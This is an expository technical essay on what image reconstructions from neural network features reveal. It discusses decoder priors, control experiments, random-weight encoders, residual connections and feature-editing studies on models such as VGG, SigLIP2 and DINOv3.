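Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two such methods that use text-guided diffusion models. Both produced good reconstructions on the dataset they were designed for. On another dataset, whose test images shared no categories with its training images, the reconstructions still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. Even when the originals were simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic images. An older method that adjusts an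 image to match a classifier's features gave faithful results on both datasets.

Shirakawa and colleagues then shuffled each voxel's values across the test images, which removed all information about any particular image. They generated five pictures for each original and chose the one most similar to it, as one of the two methods had done. Some of the chosen pictures were convincing, although the selection was the only step that used information about the original.

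The first dataset made this easier because its images fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes or tennis. When Shirakawa and colleagues left one group out of training, the model often failed to assign any of its images to the right group. Yet a common score, which asks whether a prediction is closer to the true image than to another test image, often stayed above the chance level of 50%. They explain this with a simple formula. If the test images come equally from k categories, and the model can only compare categories, with accuracy q, then

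$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5+\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)q$$

With two categories and q = 1, the score is 75%, although the model cannot distinguish any two images within a category.

They also gave the generators the true features of each image instead of features predicted from brain activity. The text-guided methods still produced pictures with the right subject but the wrong appearance, so better brain data would not have fixed the problem.

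In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how little of the brain recording a reconstruction needs. They compressed about 14,000 voxels into a bottleneck of 50 numbers, which they then gave to one of the same methods. The pictures kept 89% of the original score for pixel correlation and 95% for similarity in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. A baseline trained on random noise instead of brain data also scored well, so part of these percentages doesn't depend on the recording. Mayo and colleagues recommend reporting this baseline, the best score the generator can reach from true features, and the scores for a range of bottleneck sizes. All three could also be measured for a pooling layer.

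### Decoders that recover too little

A decoder can also make the features seem to retain less information than they do, because another decoder might reconstruct the images from the same features with less error.

*It's Not Too Late to Boost Your Latents* (2026) gave a decoder extra features computed from the compressed image features it already received. One version predicted the extra features directly, and another reconstructed the image first and ran a vision network on the result. Neither version added information about the original image, but both improved PSNR and rFID, so the decoder without them had not reached the lowest possible error. The extra features may have helped the decoder use its input better, or they may have brought in knowledge from the vision network's training.

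Training decoders of several sizes is a partial check on whether the decoder limits the reconstruction. In *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), decoders with 85 million, 300 million and 450 million weights reached PSNRs of 27.6, 29.3 and 29.7 dB. The first increase in size cut the squared error by about a third, and the second by less than a tenth. Testing only the smallest decoder would have led to a large underestimate of what the features retain. But a plateau doesn't prove that the error has reached its minimum, because all three decoders share a design and training recipe.

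Features that differ from the decoder's training features cause a similar underestimate. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* gave generated seven-layer features to a decoder trained on the average of 23 DINOv3 layers, and found that the decoder works only on inputs close to that average.

The strength of the prior affects how deep into a network reconstruction seems possible. Shirakawa and colleagues recovered images from VGG19, a 19-layer classifier, by searching for an image with matching features. With no added assumptions about images, this worked up to about layer 11. It worked up to layer 13 when the image was generated by an untrained network, which favours image-like structure, and up to layer 15 with a generator trained on photographs. The stronger priors may have supplied detail missing from the features, or helped the search find detail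 that the features did determine.

Image recovery is easier to interpret without a decoder trained on photographs. In *Readout Representation*, a study from the same research group, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani inverted features by optimisation, using at most an untrained network as a prior. They closely recovered images from the lower and middle layers of VGG19, even after adding strong noise to the features. With no trained decoder to supply it, the recovered detail must have come from the features. Failure to recover an image this way would be less informative, because the optimisation can get stuck.

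### Controls for a pooling experiment

The simplest control is a second decoder with the same architecture, loss and training images but uninformative features, for instance with each image paired with the features of another. If trained with squared error, it should learn to output the average image. A generative version will produce realistic images with the wrong content. The control's score on each measure shows how much the decoder achieves without useful features.

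Comparison with this baseline does not reveal the colour problem. Suppose that half of all patches have the texture of grass and 90% of those are green, while only 10% of the other patches are green. If green is coded as 1 and any other colour as 0, the best output without features is 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. With a grey descriptor that identifies the texture, the best outputs are 0.9 for grass and 0.1 for everything else, and the error falls to 0.09. The decoder beats the baseline and explains 64% of the variance in colour, even though the descriptor is the same for a green lawn and a brown one.

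The same effect can hide the loss of information in a pooling layer. If the maps before the layer determined the colour exactly and the pooled maps kept only the texture, the error would rise from 0 to just 0.09, because the decoder would fill in most of the missing information from what it learned about grass in training.

A stricter baseline would use features from another image of the same category, so that identifying the category, such as a lawn, would not raise the decoder's score. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose such a control for reconstructions of mental images, but they have not validated their measure on independent data.

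Picking out the original from similar images is also a better test of a reconstruction than judging its realism. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) compares how often a reconstruction passes a test when it contains information about the target and when it doesn't. In its illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, a ratio of 1.06, so looking realistic is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is to pick out the original from 100 similar images, the rates might be 90% and 1%, a ratio of 90.

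The measure should also be independent of the decoder's training. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe reconstructions made to match predicted CLIP features. Pairwise identification of the right image was about 75% accurate with CLIP features but little better than chance with pixel correlation. A decoder trained with LPIPS has a similar advantage when scored with LPIPS.

Testing a decoder on images unlike its training set, such as diagrams or random text, shows whether it depends on familiar content. If it turns a plain triangle into a plausible photograph, the sharp detail in its other reconstructions is weak evidence of what the features retain. A blurred or distorted triangle is harder to interpret, because the features may have lost the shape or may lie outside the range the decoder learned to handle. More varied training images can reduce this problem. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues,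 spreading a fixed amount of training data over more groups allowed a linear model to identify groups it had never seen.

The most specific control is a pair of images that differ only in the detail being tested. For colour, the pair could be a green lawn and a brown lawn that look identical in greyscale. In the example above, the decoder outputs 0.9 for both, which gives an average squared error of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from always outputting 0.5. For pooling, the second image could have a bright dot moved one pixel to the right, or fine stripes with black and white swapped.

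If the pooled features of the two images are identical, no decoder can distinguish them, and a correct reconstruction of either image comes from luck or the decoder's prior. If the features differ and the reconstructions differ in the same way as the images, the detail survived pooling. If the features differ but the reconstructions don't, a larger decoder, or one trained on many such pairs, may still recover the detail.

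## Retained information and information the network uses

A decoder can recover details that the network never uses. In one comparison of vision encoders, the best reconstructions came from an untrained transformer with random weights. Showing that a network relies on a detail requires changing that detail inside the network and checking whether the network's output changes.

### Details that later layers ignore

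The last pooling output of AlexNet has 9,216 values, and the next layer, FC6, computes 4,096 weighted sums of them. If W is the matrix of weights and z the pooled output, any change d with Wd = 0 leaves FC6 exactly as it was:

$$W(z+d) = Wz$$

A matrix of this shape has at least 5,120 such independent directions. A decoder trained on the pooled output can use all of them, so some of the detail that Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered may never have reached the rest of the network. The linear classifier that Calvo-González and colleagues trained on DINOv3 discards even more, since it uses only the average of all tokens.

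The same gap exists for probes, small models trained to predict some property from a network's features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that features can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. Amnesic probing tests for this by removing the information a probe has found and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), this work found that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance for the task.

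A network may also use information that a decoder fails to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects, using probes and patching, which overwrites some of a network's activations to test whether its prediction changes. In the middle layers, patching changed predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction.

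### Encoders with random weights

An untrained network is a useful control because any detail in its features did not come from training. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained decoders on features from VGG16 and AlexNet, using both pretrained and small random weights for these networks. The decoders minimised squared error on ImageNet, as in Dosovitskiy and Brox's work. Their input was each block's features just before its pooling layer.

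Images reconstructed from the random VGG16's features had much lower error than those from the pretrained network's. The error rose steeply with depth for the pretrained network but only slowly for the random one. The features of the fifth block have passed through four max-pooling layers and contain only three quarters as many values as the image, yet the random network's reconstructions from them were still fairly accurate. For AlexNet, the errors of the random and pretrained networks differed very little at the third convolutional layer.

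He and colleagues suggest two reasons: training for classification may discard irrelevant detail or store it in a form that is harder to decode. Reconstruction error alone can't distinguish between them. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) also reports a lower reconstruction loss for an untrained classifier than for a trained one, but an encoder optimised for reconstruction did significantly better than the untrained classifier.

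He and colleagues then gave the decoder random weights as well, so neither network had been trained on photographs. Reconstructions from the first three blocks of VGG16 still showed positions and outlines, and those from the fourth showed a very rough outline, but the colours were lost. The outlines therefore can't come from anything the decoder learned from photographs.

*LongCat-Next* extends the comparison to newer encoders, each paired with the same kind of small transformer decoder:

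| Frozen encoder | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 20.88 | 0.509 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 21.86 | 0.581 | 0.89 |
| ViT-B/16, random weights | 30.52 | 0.887 | 0.58 |
| Qwen encoder, before the merger | 18.16 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

PSNR does not measure what an encoder has learned to represent, since the random transformer, which was never trained, has the highest PSNR in the table. Its squared error is about a seventh of the pretrained transformer's, although the two have the same architecture. ResNet50 has the best rFID, but its PSNR is almost 10 dB lower than the random transformer's.

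The Meituan team's tentative explanation is that the outputs of a random transformer may resemble "noise-like signals" that a decoder can easily clean up, and that the network's residual connections may preserve some of the original pixel information. The first part is hard to assess because a frozen network with random weights always gives the same output for the same image. Its features may look like noise, but they contain no noise for the decoder to remove.

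### How residual connections carry pixels

If x₀ holds the first tokens and F_l is the update that block l adds to its input through a residual connection, the final tokens are

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} F_l(x_{l-1})$$

The original x₀ is still one of the terms in the sum. In ViT-B/16, x₀ retains almost all the information in the image, because each token has as many numbers as its patch has pixel values, and a random square matrix is invertible with probability 1.

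*LongCat-Next* goes too far in stating that this path ensures that later layers do not overwrite fine detail. A block with F(x) = −x would erase its input completely. Recovery is guaranteed only if the updates change slowly enough with the input. Suppose that for some c below 1, the updates for two inputs x and x′ never differ by more than c‖x − x′‖. Then

$$\lVert x+F(x)-x'-F(x')\rVert \ge (1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

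so different inputs always give different outputs. With c = 0.1, twelve such blocks would preserve at least 0.9¹² = 28% of the distance between any two inputs. Small random weights make small updates more likely, while training can produce updates that cancel part of the input. The pretrained ViT-B/16 has the same residual connections as the random one and still scored 8.7 dB lower.

Residual connections also can't be the whole explanation, since VGG16 has none and showed the same advantage for random weights. Its early layers have many more values than the image, and random filters differ enough from one another for the extra values to carry additional information about the image.

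### SigLIP2 with a random input projection

In *UniSpace*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) replaced the patch embedding of a trained SigLIP2 encoder, the linear projection that makes its first tokens, with a random one. They kept every transformer block frozen with its trained weights and trained identical decoders on features from different depths.

| Patch embedding | PSNR at the embedding | PSNR at the last layer |
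|---|---|---|
| pretrained | 39.29 dB | 20.96 dB |
| random | 39.68 dB | 24.66 dB |

By the last layer, the random embedding gives less than half the squared error of the pretrained one. The two embeddings are about equally easy to decode, so this difference arises as the tokens pass through the same frozen blocks. The blocks can therefore carry pixel detail, since changing the input projection reduced the error.

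Yan and colleagues conclude that SigLIP2 selectively suppresses detail. On their account, the pretrained embedding produces patterns that the blocks learned to turn into abstract content, discarding whatever that doesn't require. Random tokens don't trigger this processing, so more of the input survives along the residual path. But they also destroy SigLIP2's learned representation, so here too the version that reconstructs better is useless for recognising anything.

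The claim that the patch embedding is the bottleneck, rather than the blocks, is too strong for this experiment. Even with the random embedding, PSNR falls by 15 dB between the first tokens and the last layer, a 32-fold increase in squared error. The scale of the random tokens could also matter. Transformer blocks of this type normalise their input before computing an update, so larger tokens don't produce larger updates and are harder to overwrite. Repeating the test with random projections at several scales would show how much of the 3.7 dB comes from scale.

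A follow-up by Yan and colleagues gives stronger evidence that the blocks can carry detail. They kept the original embedding and added a second one, which they trained for reconstruction together with the decoder. Its tokens went through the same frozen blocks, and a learned projection then reduced each token to 128 numbers. Adding these to the ordinary SigLIP2 tokens gave a PSNR of 29.64 dB, compared with 19.35 dB for a representation autoencoder on SigLIP2 alone. With DINOv2, PSNR rose from 18.86 to 30.84 dB. As with any jointly trained encoder, this measures what the blocks can carry, and the original SigLIP2 tokens still lack the detail.

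### Defining representation by recovery

*Readout Representation*, by Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, responds to the gap between retention and use by defining representation without reference to use. A feature vector h represents a signal s if a chosen readout procedure π recovers s from it (π(h) = s), regardless of what caused h. Many feature vectors can then represent the same image, and the researchers measure how far the set of these vectors extends.

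They inverted the features of 64 photographs after adding Gaussian noise, with an untrained network as the prior. The distance between clean and noisy features is 1 minus their correlation. To reach a distance c, the noise variance σ² has to satisfy

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} \approx \frac{1}{(1-c)^2}-1$$

An image's representation size is the largest distance at which the recovered image still has a correlation above 0.9 with the original. The table gives average sizes for the first layer of each block in VGG19, where one max-pooling layer separates each block from the next. The last column gives the result of applying the formula to the average size.

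| Features | Max-pooling layers passed | Values relative to the image | Representation size | Noise variance relative to the features' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixels (control) | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| block 1 | 0 | 21 | 0.81 | 27 |
| block 2 | 1 | 11 | 0.78 | 20 |
| block 3 | 2 | 5.3 | 0.73 | 13 |
| block 4 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| block 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

In the first block, the image can still be recovered when the noise has 27 times the variance of the features. The pixel control shows that the search's bias toward image-like results explains only a small part of this tolerance. Most of it comes from redundancy, because many feature values depend on the same pixels and their noise partly cancels. The redundancy shrinks as pooling removes positions, but the convolutions between pooling layers also change the features, so this decline isn't due to pooling alone.

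Under this definition, any recoverable information counts as represented, even if the network does not use it. An untrained VGG16 would represent photographs too. The result also depends on how the information is read out. Images of random static had a representation size of zero in every layer, perhaps because the search is biased towards image-like results and cannot easily produce static.

The framework does allow a readout π that is closer to what the network uses. In one example, a person mistakes a rope for a snake, and π is the person's own report. For a classifier, π could be its remaining layers. The representation size would then measure how far the features can move before the predicted class changes. Comparing this with the size for image recovery would separate the information the network uses from the information its features retain. The published evidence on this is limited.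 Images that VGG19 classified correctly had larger sizes than misclassified ones, especially in later layers, but there were only eight of each.

### Swapping colours in the features

Reconstruction says more about an encoder when researchers edit the features and predict how the picture should change. Allakhverdov and colleagues did this with colour in SigLIP2. They took 1,024 photographs, made a copy of each with the red and blue channels swapped, and looked for a single matrix Q that turns each token f of the original into the matching token f* of the copy:

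$$\min_Q \sum \lVert Qf - f^*\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad Q^\top Q = I,\;\; QQ = I$$

The first condition makes Q orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. The second requires that applying Q twice restores the original, as swapping two channels twice does. A matrix that meets both conditions leaves some directions unchanged and reverses the others. For a single pixel, swapping red and blue leaves green and the sum of red and blue unchanged, but flips the sign of the difference between red and blue.

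Allakhverdov and colleagues applied Q to the features of new photographs and decoded the result. The pictures were nearly identical to reconstructions of photographs with swapped pixels. The decoder could not have learned this operation, because they trained it on ordinary images without reference to Q. They also fitted a matrix without either condition, and its eigenvalues still clustered near 1 and −1. This fit uses only the encoder's features, so it shows that SigLIP2 itself stores this colour change as a nearly fixed transformation of each token.

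The decoder makes the change visible. If it is insensitive to small errors in Qf, the decoded pictures will match even where Qf differs from f*, so measuring the distance between Qf and f* on new images would be a more direct check.

Another of their experiments is weaker evidence. They fitted a linear map from the features of grey images to the features of the colour originals, and the decoded pictures had convincing colours for grass, sky and skin. But the fitted map supplies the usual colours for these things, much as a decoder's prior can. The encoder contributes only information about texture and objects, in a form that a linear map can use.

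None of this shows that SigLIP2 uses colour. The model matches images with captions, so a test is still needed in which the edited tokens are passed through the rest of the model. If a photograph of a red bus then matches "a blue bus" better than "a red bus", the model's output depends on the colour information that Q changes.

### Editing one sparse feature

Most properties can't be changed with a simple pixel operation like a channel swap, so the direction to edit has to come from the features themselves. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) finds such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token as a sum of a few directions from a learned set (here, about 32 of 16,384). Each direction is called a "sparse feature" and ideally corresponds to one visual property.

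To edit feature k, they multiply its activation z_k by a factor γ and add only the resulting difference to the original token h:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k w_k$$

where w_k is the feature's direction. Errors in the sparse autoencoder's own reconstruction therefore don't affect the rest of the token. They make this edit just before the encoder's last block, in the patches where the feature is most active, then run the last block and decode the result with the decoder of Singh and colleagues.

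The bird photographs that most activated one feature showed pale tails, but the feature could also have encoded the tail's pose or whether the bird was flying. Increasing the feature turned the tail white in the reconstruction, which suggested that it encoded colour. To test such explanations, Gu and colleagues asked a language model which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. On one set of bird photographs with DINOv3, the language model was 73.0% accurate when it saw examples of high and low activation, and 74.8% accurate when it also saw the edited reconstructions. Adding the edits improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

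The pictures reflect the edits imperfectly. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the encoder, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The encoder, the sparse autoencoder and the decoder could each contribute to the failures.

A further experiment separates the encoder's response from the decoder's. Besides the patch tokens, DINOv3 has a [CLS] token, which gathers information from the whole image. Gu and colleagues chose sparse features of this token as targets and used gradients to find the patch features that influence them. They then made equal-sized edits to the patches, either along the raw gradient or along a combination of up to 256 patch features. The table shows how much the target changed inside the encoder and how much it changed after decoding the patches into an image and encoding that image again.

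| Edit | Strength | Change inside the encoder | Change after decoding and re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw gradient | 0.01 | 180.9 | 28.7 |
| 256 sparse features | 0.01 | 50.7 | 12.6 |
| raw gradient | 0.03 | 342.5 | −18.5 |
| 256 sparse features | 0.03 | 99.8 | 33.9 |

The changes inside the encoder don't involve the decoder. They show that DINOv3's last block uses these directions in the patch tokens when it computes the [CLS] token, which is a limited form of use. The changes after re-encoding also depend on the decoder. At the higher strength, the gradient edit greatly increased the target inside the encoder, but the decoded picture collapsed and the target appeared to fall when judged from the picture alone.

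The [CLS] token is an intermediate result, so showing that a prediction depends on tail colour would require adding a bird classifier on top of DINOv3 and checking that increasing the white-tail feature shifts its predictions towards white-tailed species. As Gu and colleagues note, a changed prediction alone would not identify the visual property responsible. The decoded picture would still be needed to show what the edit changed visually.

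### Testing the network's own output

The simplest test of whether a network uses a detail retained by a pooling layer needs no decoder. It compares the network's outputs for the image pairs from the decoder controls, which differ only in one detail, such as a dot's position. If no connection bypasses the layer, all the image information that later layers receive has passed through it, so different outputs show that the detail survived pooling and affected the result. Dosovitskiy and Brox's recoloured apple passes this test, because the change in colour changed AlexNet's top answer.

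Testing where the pooled features store a detail, and whether it helps with the task, requires editing the features at the pooling layer, because a difference in output shows neither. Differences in pooled features between many pairs of images that differ in the detail give candidate directions for it. Replacing an image's values along those directions with values from another image removes the detail while keeping the features within their usual range. The accuracy of the rest of the network on the edited features then shows whether the loss matters. Changing the features by the same amount along random directions serves as a control. Decoding the edited features shows whether the edit also altered something else, such as the dot's brightness.

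If accuracy stays the same, the conclusion applies only to that task. A classifier may not use an object's exact position, while a segmentation network that takes the same pooled features as input depends on it.
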